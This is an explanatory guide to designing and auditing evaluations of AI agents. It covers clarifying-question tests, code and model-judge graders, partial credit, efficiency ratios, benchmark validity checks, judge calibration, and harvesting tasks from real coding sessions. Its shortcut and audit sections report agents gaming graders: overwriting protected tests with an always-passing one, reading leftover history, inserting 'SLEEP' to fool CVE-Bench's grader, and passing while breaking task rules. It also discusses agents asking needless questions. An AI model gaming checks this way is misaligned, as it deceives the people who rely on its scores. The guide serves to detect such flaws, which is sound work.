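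Instructions can change the result as much as a new model does. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of task in commercial harnesses, then added detailed guidance on when to ask and a custom tool for asking. Codex with GPT-5.5 went from 7% to 53%, while Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 went only from 3% to 15%. One version of the guidance told agents that even implicit answers in the code were not good enough. This helped Claude Code on HiL-Bench, where every task has gaps that the code can't fill. In ordinary work, the same rule could make an agent ask about things it could have looked up.

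### Cases where the agent should not ask

HiL-Bench penalizes irrelevant questions, but every one of its tasks is missing information. The problem is bigger for a team that tests only unclear requests without such a penalty, because an agent that asks about everything will get a perfect score. Anthropic warns that one-sided evaluations lead to one-sided optimization.

Its own example is web search in Claude's chat product. The developers wanted the model to research extensively when a question called for it, but not to search for things it already knew. They wrote queries that should trigger a search, such as one about the weather, and queries that the model should answer from memory, such as "who founded Apple?" Fixing too little searching tended to risk causing too much, and vice versa, so the team needed many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the evaluation. The example illustrates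 the method, but Anthropic doesn't report figures that would show how much it improved the product.

In a set of 20 unclear and 20 clear requests, an agent that always asks and an agent that never asks would both score 50%, so the two halves should have separate pass rates. *CLEAT* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to ask, plots how often each agent asks about vague instructions against how often it correctly decides whether to ask. Agents with similar asking rates differed substantially in accuracy.

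The clear cases should be hard enough to tempt the agent into asking. The programming team could write three kinds. In the first and simplest, the prompt names the payment timeout, as in the code above. In the second, the prompt is still vague but a note in the project says the search timeout must never change, so the agent should read the note and act. In the third, the request leaves open something that doesn't matter, such as where in the file to put a comment. Keeping the project and most of the wording the same makes it easier to attribute a difference in behaviour to the missing information. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this design on a larger scale, with one complete version and six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks.

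Including irrelevant facts in a task can reveal when an agent asks questions without much judgement. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave agents 43 planning problems, such as scheduling drivers, and gave an operator facts that the agents lacked. Optimization software determined which of these facts would change the best plan, and Zhou added similarly worded facts that would not. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. A test that counted only the facts that mattered would have missed how little the models distinguished between the two kinds.

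An even split between clear and unclear requests is convenient for development but doesn't reproduce the mix in real use. Suppose an agent asks questions on about 90% of unclear requests and 10% of clear ones. In the set of 40, it asks 18 needed questions and 2 needless ones, so 10% of its questions are needless. If only 20 of every 100 real requests are unclear, it asks 18 needed questions and 8 needless ones, so 31% are needless. *CONTRA* (2026) uses a benchmark with the opposite imbalance, 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 complete ones. Its precision figures count questions on complete tasks as errors, but because the benchmark has so few complete tasks, the figures would still understate how often an agent would ask needless questions of users whose requests are mostly clear.

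### Code, model judges and people

The timeout test uses code for most of its checks and a model judge for one. A person has a part too, before any trial runs:

| Grader | Job in the timeout tasks | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Compare the settings before and after | Fast, cheap, same verdict every time | Can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form |
| Model judge | Decide whether a question is about which timeout to change | Handles free text and many phrasings | Can vary between runs and needs checking against people |
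| Person | Decide whether the request really needs a question | Can apply expert judgement | Slow and expensive |

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, model judges where necessary, and people mainly to validate the other two. LangChain takes a similar approach for Deep Agents. It uses code for most of its own tests, exact matching for tasks from the function-calling benchmark BFCL, and a model judge when correctness depends on meaning, such as whether the agent saved the right thing to memory.

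In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts spent 89 hours reviewing 496 runs, or almost 11 minutes per run. At that rate, experts would need 108 hours to grade a suite of 200 tasks with three trials each, every time the team changed a prompt.

When a task needs both code and a model judge, the order matters. In Tool-Veritas, a benchmark by Vaghasiya and colleagues, code first checks facts such as whether a file exists or a database record has changed. A model judge then assesses qualities such as clarity and adherence to policy, but it can't override a failed check. An agent that writes a polished confirmation of a booking it never made therefore fails. The grader's verdict matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases. In the other 19, it failed runs that the experts would have passed. The design reduces false passes, but the code checks may cause some of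 these false failures.

Anthropic also advises letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information and using a separate judge for each quality. In the timeout test, a single yes-or-no question about the subject of the agent's message is easier to check against human labels than a 1-to-10 rating of the agent's communication.

### Grading the path or the outcome

Anthropic prefers to grade what an agent produced and advises against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designer didn't foresee. Some published tests do check individual steps. LangChain checks whether an agent ran independent tool calls in parallel. Sample code from Mullen and Gunderman at Google tests an agent with a question about the weather in Mountain View and fails it if it doesn't call the search tool.

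Checking a step works well for the weather request, which is a simple task. The right answer changes by the hour, so a grader that checked only the answer would need its own live source, and it would often pass an agent that guessed "sunny" in California. Anthropic's objection still applies if the test accepts only the search tool, because the test would then fail an agent that gets the forecast directly from a weather service.

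*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) avoids this problem by listing the effects an agent must achieve in each task, the tools that can achieve each effect, and which effects must come before others. Any route that satisfies the list passes. Of 4,651 required effects, 15.5% allow at least two interchangeable tools, and some allow twelve.

On some simple tasks, checking a step adds little. LangChain's *Evaluating Deep Agents*, from December 2025, describes a calendar agent whose user wants no meetings before 9 am. The test checks that the agent called the editing tool on its memory file, that it told the user, and that the file now contains the preference. Which tool the agent used hardly matters if the preference is in the file, but an agent that wrote the same line with a shell command would fail the test.

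For an open-ended task, such as fixing a fault that sometimes charges customers twice, a grader might require the agent to read the payment code, edit it and then run the tests. An agent that began by writing a new test to reproduce the fault would break that order but do better work. It makes more sense to run a thorough set of hidden tests on the finished code. Mullen and Gunderman also recommend outcome checks for complex tasks, and LangChain found that the final output can matter more than the path in coding and research. Anthropic's sample coding task includes required calls for reading, editing and testing, but only to illustrate the range of graders. The three companies disagree less than their examples suggest, since none of them recommends a fixed sequence for open-ended work.

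When the correct end state is the same as the starting state, outcome checks can pass an agent that never handled the request. In one retail task that Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed, a customer wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the conversation to a human without using the return tool, the database didn't change, and the grader counted this as a pass. A test that an agent refuses a forbidden refund has the same problem, since an agent that crashes immediately also issues no refund. Such tests need evidence from the trace that the agent understood and handled the request.

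A good result can also come from a poor process. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and classified 10.7% as "lucky passes", with repeated blind attempts, reintroduced bugs or no verification. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. To allow for different approaches, the study merged at least five successful runs of each task into a branching map of known solutions and compared every other run with it. But it set the cutoff for "lucky" at a score that separated passing from failing runs in a pilot. A lucky pass therefore resembles a failed run, but its code isn't necessarily worse than that of other successful runs.

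A step belongs in the pass condition when the user needs it to happen or when you can't tell from the outcome whether it did. Asking before a risky edit and looking up live data both qualify. Reading a file before editing it usually doesn't, because the quality of the edit will show whether the agent understood the code.

Teams that do check a step can often save time by running only that step. About half of LangChain's tests in 2025 gave the agent a prepared history and examined its next action. For the timeout task, the history would end just after the agent had read the settings file, and the agent should then ask a question. But this test would fail an agent that sensibly looked through the change history for a clue first. Vercel's *Agents are users, so your software needs evals* recommends the cheapest kind of test that can catch the problem. A single decision can show whether an agent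 chose the right command, but only a full run can show that an agent ordered a hot latte for a customer who wanted an iced one.

### Partial credit

When a task has several parts, a grader can require all of them or give credit for each. Anthropic favours partial credit. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately, and a grader that requires every part would score them the same.

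The timeout task should be graded pass or fail. An agent that guesses correctly leaves the payment timeout at 30 and the search timeout at 10. If each setting and each of the two checks on the question earned a quarter of the credit, this agent would get 50% for the behaviour the test is meant to catch. The team can still log each check to see why a run failed.

Open-ended tasks should allow partial credit. If a research report should contain ten key facts, one with nine is much more useful than one with two, but a pass mark of ten would give both a zero. Some requirements should still be absolute, such as not inventing a source. A grader can give zero to any report that breaks an absolute requirement and score the others by the share of key facts they cover.

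HiL-Bench shows why the extra detail is useful. GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost the same share of tasks, 21% and 20%, but their Ask-F1 scores were 30% and 43%. A developer working on clarifying questions would learn much more from the Ask-F1 scores than from the pass rates.

Separate scores are safer than a blend when the parts measure different things. Huang and colleagues record whether an agent completed the work and whether it obeyed the task's restrictions, including ones it could learn only by asking. When the restrictions were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points but compliance fell by 73.0. Averaging the two would show a drop of about 38 points and hide that agents were finishing the work by breaking the rules. Their agents also received no replies to questions, so a run in which the agent stopped to ask counted as incomplete even when asking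 was right. The timeout test avoids this by supplying an answer.

### Measuring efficiency

Two agents can pass the same task at very different cost. LangChain first checks which models are accurate enough and only then compares their efficiency. Its example is the request "What is the current time and weather where I live?" The *ideal trajectory*, a path to a correct result with no unnecessary actions, takes 4 steps, 4 tool calls and about 8 seconds. The agent identifies the user, looks up the location, fetches the time and weather together, and answers. Another run is also correct, but it makes an unneeded call, fetches things one at a time and takes 14 seconds:

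| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step ratio | 6 steps / 4 ideal steps | 1.5 |
| Tool call ratio | 5 calls / 4 ideal calls | 1.25 |
| Latency ratio | 14 seconds / 8 ideal seconds | 1.75 |
| Solve rate | 4 ideal steps / 14 seconds | 0.29 steps per second |

Lower is better for the three ratios, and higher is better for the solve rate, which is zero if the answer is wrong. The ideal run would have a solve rate of 0.5. Calculating the solve rate doesn't require an estimate of the ideal time, which is useful because response times depend on the model's provider as well as on the agent's choices.

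For simple tasks, a developer can usually work out the ideal path by hand. For open-ended ones, LangChain uses the best run from any model so far and updates it when a better one appears. The choice of ideal path doesn't affect a comparison of two models on one task, because both step counts are divided by the same number, but it can reverse a comparison over several tasks.

Suppose model A takes 8 steps on one task and 10 on another, while model B takes 4 and 16. The ideal for the first task is 4 steps. The best run so far on the second task took 10, so the team uses that as the ideal. A's average ratio of actual to ideal steps is then 1.5 and B's is 1.3, which makes B look more efficient. Later, a new model solves the second task in 5 steps. With 5 as the ideal, A's average becomes 2.0 and B's 2.1, so A now looks more efficient although neither model has changed. Teams should therefore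 store the raw counts and recalculate old ratios whenever they revise an ideal path.

Including unnecessary steps in the ideal path also inflates the solve rate. If someone had listed 8 steps for the weather request, the 14-second run would score 0.57 instead of 0.29, and its step ratio would be 0.75, which would make the run look better than ideal.

The ideal path also has to include the behaviour under test. In the timeout task, an agent that guesses can read the file, edit it and report back in 3 steps, while one that asks needs 4. If the team based the ideal path on a fast run in which the agent happened to guess right, the agent that asked would have a step ratio of 1.33, and a developer trying to lower that number might stop the agent from asking.

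## Checking that the test measures what it claims to

Published benchmarks sometimes pass agents that lack the behaviour being tested and fail agents that have it. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular agent benchmarks for two properties. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

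A team can check for such flaws in five ways. It can run the reference solution, an agent that does nothing, and a deliberate shortcut; then have two experts grade the same runs; and finally read traces of passes and failures. The first three checks need only scripts, and the team knows in advance whether each run should pass. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends similar "control submissions" for checking grading rubrics.

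### Run the reference solution

The reference solution should pass every time, but a few successful runs don't prove that the answer is stable. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers by running the papers' code. Its builders ran the code for each task three times, and for one task all three runs gave the same answer. Several agents later failed that task without any visible mistake. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that two more runs showed the answer varied at random.

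The team should also compare the environment before and after the run. MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated medical records. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), when an agent writes to a record, its harness reports success but changes nothing, and the grader scores the agent's message. The benchmark's paper documents this simplification, but the agent isn't told. An agent that checked the record afterwards would find its change missing and might waste time trying again.

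A grader can accept the reference solution and still reject other correct answers. Anthropic describes Terminal-Bench tasks that asked for a script without naming a file path, although the tests expected a particular one. Whoever wrote the tests would naturally save the reference script there, so it helps to have a colleague who has seen only the task description write a second solution. The audit rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) likewise counts it as a fault when the tests would reject what most competent solvers would write.

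Some faults show up only at the edge of the pass condition. METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had several tasks that told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required a score above it. Anthropic reports that models such as Claude lost credit for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal scored better. A reference solution that scored exactly the stated threshold would have failed and exposed the mismatch, but one that scored well above it would have passed without revealing the problem. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or the effect on any model's score.

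### Run an agent that does nothing

Next, the team runs a script that ends the session immediately, which should fail every task. In τ-bench, some airline customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent returning empty replies scored 38% on the airline set, because such tasks make up 38% of it. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

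Another 2% of the airline tasks only require the agent's message to contain certain text from the database, so an agent could pass by copying the entire database into its reply. Model judges can make similar mistakes. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the judge accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A".

The do-nothing script fails both timeout tests because each requires a changed setting. Tasks that should end with nothing changed, such as the test of a forbidden refund, also need evidence from the trace.

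### Try a shortcut

Someone should then try to pass the test without doing the work it is meant to require. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published an example in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, November 2026). It adapts a task in which an agent has to fit curves to the peaks in a spectrum measured from graphene, then report a ratio that indicates defects in the material.

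*Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of the guide, reports that a script got the expected ratio on all eight tasks by reading off the heights of the peaks, without fitting any curves. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the guide adds a check on the fitted values for each peak.

An agent can also take a shortcut by tampering with the grader's files. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive that the agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an advantage by reading the change history left over from earlier trials. Starting each trial in a clean environment prevents this.

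Zhu, Jin and colleagues found another kind of shortcut in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause with the command `SLEEP` and infers hidden information from the delay. The grader looked only for `SLEEP` in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points.

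The timeout test has a loophole too. It records the settings only when the agent asks its question, so an agent could change the search timeout, change it back, then ask and still pass, even though the wrong setting had been live for a while. A scripted run that does this would expose the problem, and the team could fix it by checking the trace for earlier edits.

### Have two experts grade the same runs

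Scripts can't show whether the pass condition itself is sensible, so two people who know the work should grade the same runs without seeing each other's verdicts or the grader's.

Raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose each expert passes 40 of 50 runs, and they agree on 42. That is 84% agreement, but two people who passed 80% of runs at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa measures how far the experts got from chance towards perfect agreement:

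$$\kappa=\frac{0.84-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.5.$$

It also helps to count agreement separately for each kind of case. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), agents work through an analysis in stages and must decide whether to continue or stop. Blinded experts agreed with the benchmark's label on 39 of 40 "stop" decisions but only 16 of 20 "continue" decisions. The combined figure, 55 of 60, does not show this difference. The researchers examined the five disagreements and left all the labels unchanged.

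When experts disagree, the written criteria are often incomplete. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) includes a study of nine practitioners who graded model outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, an effect the paper calls *criteria drift*. For example, a grader might accept any clarifying question at first, then set a limit after reading a run in which the agent asked five. Labels made before that change follow a different rule from those made after it. A team should therefore expect to revise the pass condition after the first batch, regrade that batch, and measure agreement on new runs.

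### Read passes as well as failures

Traces show why a run passed or failed. In the Hugging Face example, each model attempted each of the eight tasks three times. The model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 of its 24 runs, 11 because there was no result file and two because of a bad fit. A developer who saw only the score might have tried to improve the model's curve fitting, when the more common problem was the missing result file.

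In other cases, a run is marked as a failure even though the agent did nothing wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of failed runs from five benchmarks, which found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. Graders had rejected acceptable work in 10.7% of the runs, and broken tasks accounted for another 4.7%. The audit covered only failures, so it can't show how many passes were wrong.

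CORE-Bench illustrates the danger of accepting failures without investigating them. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on its hardest level using the benchmark's own harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the model in Claude Code instead and found several grading faults. The benchmark's maintainers report in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the new harness raised the score to 78%. They then accepted answers that the grader had wrongly rejected in eight tasks and removed one task whose data was no longer online, which brought the score to 95%.

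Most of the grading faults came from rounding or from questions with more than one valid reading. To allow for small variations, the maintainers had calculated an accepted range from three runs of each paper's code. The usual range for one new result is

$$\bar{x}\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the $n$ runs, $s$ is their standard deviation and $t$ sets the confidence level. If all three runs give exactly the same number, $s$ is zero and the range shrinks to a single value. Anthropic's example is a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12.

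The harness accounted for 36 of the 53 points, more than twice as much as the grading and task corrections. It is unclear whether the original harness was faulty. The maintainers couldn't explain the jump, and the older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. A time limit can produce a similar gap. The Hugging Face guide cites an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which changing the harness cut an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but the gap narrowed when agents had more time.

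Every correction to the CORE-Bench tasks and grading raised the score, as one would expect when only failures are reviewed. Nadgir and colleagues later reviewed the passes too, and found that in 20 of the 45 tasks an agent could get the answer by reading a result file already in the project or doing something trivial with one. Another question asked for the label of the blue line in a chart, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default colours. Fifteen tasks had errors, and four of those also had shortcuts, so 31 of the 45 tasks were affected in total.

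Their method can be used for other tests. A model first flags suspicious runs, and people then check every flagged run and every failure. For each run, they ask whether the agent followed a valid process and whether it calculated the answer correctly:

| Grader's verdict | Valid process? | Correct calculation? | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Yes | No | The agent took the answer from an existing file | Remove the task |
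| Pass | No | No | The agent guessed or copied the answer | Remove the task |
| Pass | No | Yes | The agent ran only the part of the code it needed | Keep the task |
| Fail | Yes | Yes | The prompt, answer key or grader is wrong | Fix the task or grader |
| Fail | Yes | No | The agent made a calculation error | Keep the task |
| Fail | No | Yes | The agent reported its answer incorrectly | Keep the task |

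On the corrected set of 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in CORE-Agent, which narrowed the gap between the harnesses from 36 points to under 8. Better tasks and grading may explain part of the change, but the two runs also used different reasoning settings.

Agents sometimes pass a test with the correct result but break the task's rules along the way. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas that found such violations in 27% to 78% of reported successes.

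Traces matter most when a new version appears to have improved. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a talk by Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic. In his tests, a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on data analysis. Before reporting the gain, he compared the traces. The newer model tended to add `LIMIT`, which caps the number of rows returned, to its database queries, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

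Arize sells software for inspecting traces, so it has a commercial interest in the story. It doesn't describe the defect or say how much of the gain was left. The method is still sound. A developer can list the tasks on which two versions got different verdicts, find where their traces diverge and ask whether the difference would help a user.

### Calibrate the model judge

If the grader is a model, the team also needs to know how often it is wrong. People label a sample of runs as good or bad without seeing the grader's verdicts. The team can then calculate the grader's *true-positive rate*, the share of good runs it passes, and its *false-positive rate*, the share of bad runs it passes.

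Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The judge passes a share $t$ of the good runs and a share $f$ of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate $p$ is

$$p=t\theta+f(1-\theta)=f+(t-f)\theta.$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p-f}{t-f}.$$

If the judge passes 70% of all runs, including 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, the true pass rate is (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 0.71. The two kinds of error almost cancel here, so the observed score is nearly right. Rogan and Gladen introduced the formula in 1978 to correct disease rates estimated from imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and adds a method for choosing which runs to label that reduces the margin of error.

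These errors distort comparisons between versions more, because the observed rate rises by only $t-f$ for each unit of true improvement. At these error rates, a true gain of 10 points shows up as 7.

A single agreement figure doesn't reveal a judge's true-positive or false-positive rate. This judge would agree with the human labels on 87% of runs. A judge that passed every run would agree on 71%, but it could never detect an improvement because its true-positive and false-positive rates would both be 100%. The correction would require dividing by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is also unstable when the two rates are close.

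Measuring even a good judge's error rates takes many labels. With 50 good and 50 bad runs, uncertainty about the two error rates alone gives the corrected 71% a margin of about 10 points either way. The margin on a difference between versions is smaller. If the judge makes the same errors on both versions, that uncertainty changes an estimated 10-point gain by only about 2 points, though random variation between trials adds more.

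In practice, judges can do better than the one in the example. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the model recognized 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. A true difference of 10 points would therefore appear as about 8.4. The paper then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, assuming that the error rates stayed the same throughout.

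That assumption is risky when a team compares two versions of an agent. A new version might write more convincing summaries of failed work, or solve tasks in ways the judge doesn't recognize:

| Version | True pass rate | Good runs passed | Bad runs passed | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 71.4% | 90% | 20% | 70.0% |
| New, better, same judge errors | 81.4% | 90% | 20% | 77.0% |
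| New, no better, more convincing | 71.4% | 90% | 40% | 75.7% |
| New, better, unfamiliar solutions | 81.4% | 80% | 20% | 68.9% |

In the third row, the agent hasn't improved but appears to gain almost 6 points. Correcting the score with the old error rates raises this false gain to about 8 points. In the last row, a real gain of 10 points looks like a small loss.

The remedy is to label runs from both versions and measure the judge's error rates separately for each. The labellers shouldn't know which version produced a run. The team should set aside some labelled runs while it improves the judge's instructions, then measure the error rates only on those. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate than it is, because the team tuned its instructions on the same examples.

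Arize recommends versioning the judge's model, prompt, rubric and output format together, and recalibrating the judge whenever its model or the mix of tasks changes. If a team replaces the judge between two runs, the score can change even though the agent is the same. Arize also suggests having the judge cite the evidence for each verdict, so that a person can check it without reading the whole trace.

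### Repeat the checks

A task that worked when the team wrote it can break later. When Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section had stopped working because websites had changed. These broken tasks lowered one leading agent's measured performance on that section by 28 points. In the 2026 audit of computer-use benchmarks, 5 of the 23 audited failures in AssistantBench came from broken tasks, due to problems such as dead search engines and pages that required visitors to prove they were human.

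The harness can change as well. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 in two versions of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and accuracy was about 40% higher in the older one. The newer version ran about two thirds as many commands and produced a quarter as much text. A team that updates its harness automatically could mistake such a drop in accuracy for a fault in its own prompt.

Better agents reveal faults in a benchmark that weaker agents don't get far enough to trigger. When the best score on CORE-Bench was about 20%, many agents got stuck installing software and never produced an answer that could be graded wrongly. The maintainers found that automatic grading worked for about the first 80% of the benchmark, but people had to check the rest.

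Even a careful human review goes out of date. People checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified before its release, yet *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) notes that its tests can still reject working solutions, and proposes automated audits of instructions, reference solutions and environments before release. Such audits can show a person where to look, but Nadgir and colleagues caution that automated trace reading finds only the behaviours someone has told it to look for, and that some faults appear only in particular runs. A sensible routine is to rerun the three scripts after every change to the tasks, grader or environment, and to read new traces whenever a stronger model arrives or a score moves unexpectedly.

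## Building tasks from real use

The timeout task came from a session in which a coding agent changed the wrong setting. A team that needs dozens of such tasks can draw them from its own daily use of the agent (*dogfooding*), traces of users' sessions, its bug tracker and its support queue. None of these sources covers everything users do, and many entries lack details the team would need to reproduce the case.

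### What each source contains

Dogfooding usually gives the most complete record. LangChain now makes a large share of its bug fixes through Open SWE, its open-source coding agent, and stores a trace of every session. The person who made the request is a colleague, so the team can ask what they meant, and the project and tools are still available. But people who build an agent learn how to phrase requests for it and what to avoid. Their needs also often differ from those of customers. An airline's engineers, for example, rarely need to rebook a family during a strike. LangChain sells the software it uses to store these traces, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

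Traces of users' sessions contain requests in the users' own words, whether or not anyone complained. Of the four sources, only traces show how common each kind of request is. However, they often don't show whether the agent succeeded. A customer who leaves after the agent's last message may be satisfied or may have given up, and the two traces can look the same.

A bug report often includes steps to reproduce the fault, and the eventual fix provides a correct result. But bug reports differ from the requests people type to an agent. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi et al., 2026) reviewed 132 requests that developers at Meta typed to a coding assistant. Unlike public bug reports, which tend to describe symptoms and make sense on their own, these requests gave instructions and assumed knowledge of internal names, files and earlier changes. One developer wrote that a search filter was "not working properly"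 and pointed to a file where it worked.

A support queue shows which failures upset customers most, including customers who would never file a bug report. It contains few successes, and it misses people who gave up quietly or never noticed the fault, such as a passenger who accepted a worse flight than necessary. Anthropic recommends using both bug trackers and support queues, and suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures. It also says that turning user-reported failures into tests ensures that a suite reflects actual usage, but such a suite covers only what users complained about. Its pass rate therefore doesn't show how often the agent succeeds for ordinary users, though the suite is useful for deciding what to fix.

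### What a team must record to replay a case

To run the timeout session again with a new version of the agent, the team needs five things:

| What to record | In the timeout session | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The last saved version of the code (a *commit*) and any edits since | The new agent faces a different problem |
| Tools | The programs the agent could run, with their versions | It fails because a program is missing |
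| Permissions | The files, services and accounts it could read or change | It can't do the work, or it finds the answer somewhere |
| Request | The programmer's exact words and any earlier messages | The request becomes clearer or vaguer than it was |
| Accepted result | The change the programmer kept | The grader has no correct result to compare against |

In a large company, it can be impossible to restore a task's starting state. At Meta, code search covers only recent versions of the shared codebase, and command-line tools can expire after 30 to 365 days. Jha and colleagues therefore take today's code and undo only the change that answered the request. This works until later changes conflict with the reversal, so they rebuild the benchmark regularly. Their method also loses edits the developer hadn't yet committed, which they plan to start saving.

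Permissions matter because a replayed agent may be able to see information created after the original request. If a request at Meta says to fix the failure on a numbered change, the agent can look up that number in the version-control system and find the solution. Jha and colleagues remove such requests. They also warn that a tool for viewing local changes could reveal the answer by showing the agent the change the researchers had just undone. Permissions also determine what actions the agent can take. If an airline's replayed agent can issue refunds of any size, it may pass by issuing one that the real agent's account would block.

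An accepted result needs the same check as any other reference solution, because it isn't always correct. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from Meta, graded the solutions from its recorded sessions with the same criteria it used for new agents, and only 73 of 93 passed. About 35% of the unmet requirements concerned the process, such as explaining the change to the user, which finished code can't show. Some solutions were incomplete because the original work had continued in another session, and a few were wrong.

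### A public collection of coding sessions

Companies rarely publish their traces, so much of the public work relies on *SWE-chat*. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected its sessions from open-source developers who had installed Entire, a tool that saves each conversation with a coding agent alongside the code it led to. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. Entire also records whether the agent or the person wrote each committed line.

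The sessions differ considerably from a benchmark that gives the agent one complete instruction. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, while the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. The most common specific request, made in 18% of prompts, was to explain existing code.

### From sessions to tasks with SessionFarmer

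*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SessionFarmer, a system from ShanghaiTech University and ByteDance that turns such records into tasks with almost no human work. It produced 242 public tasks from an early release of SWE-chat containing 5,851 sessions.

Simple rules first removed sessions with unsuitable licences, missing projects or an unsupported format, which left 3,805 sessions. SessionFarmer then has to match sessions to pieces of work. Entire links each commit to every session open at the time, even unrelated ones, and one piece of work may continue over several sessions. SessionFarmer joins neighbouring commits that are less than a day apart and share a session. A model reads each session beside the code changes and has to cite the messages or edits that contributed to them. The session counts only if three separate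 readings agree. Two further readings divide the commits into *episodes*, each with one engineering goal, and SessionFarmer keeps an episode only if both readings give the same start and end. After limits on size and duplicates, 338 episodes remained.

The next step is to rebuild the environment. Programmers often use software that their project's files don't list, so a model looks for it in the session's commands and messages. A script then checks that each command or quotation the model cites appears there. This process found at least one unlisted program in 179 of the 242 final tasks. Another agent installs everything in a *container*, an isolated package of software that runs the same way on any machine, and scripts check that the project works there without internet access.

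An agent then writes the task statement as a list of requirements and cites the user messages that support each one. It can include only what the developer asked for or approved. It may look at the finished code to see which requests the developer completed, but not to add requirements. In one session, the developer began with "Think harder about the posts page; think about what can be improved." The developer's coding agent suggested several changes, and the developer replied "fix them all." The resulting statement has six requirements, such as making each tag link to its own page, and none of them appears in the opening message.

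To measure how much later messages matter, Lu and colleagues had a model write statements from different parts of the record. They compared these with a separate list of requirements, drawn from the full episode and the finished code:

| Material given to the model | Requirements fully covered, 34 tasks from several sessions |
|---|---|
| First message | 26% |
| First session | 54% |
| Full episode | 75% |

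For 20 tasks that came from a single session, coverage rose from 49% when the task statement was written from the first message to 78% when it was written from the full session. Some gap was inevitable because the list used to measure coverage came from the full record, but this gap is large. A team that used only the opening message would leave out much of what the developer eventually wanted, then compare the agent's work with code that did much more.

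Most of the original code changes came without new tests, so a SessionFarmer agent writes them. The tests must pass on the finished code three times, fail on the starting code, and reject every *mutant*, a copy of the finished code in which another agent has deliberately broken one requirement. The test-writing agent never sees the mutants. If a mutant passes the tests, the test-writing agent learns only which requirement the mutant breaks, in what situation, and what goes wrong.

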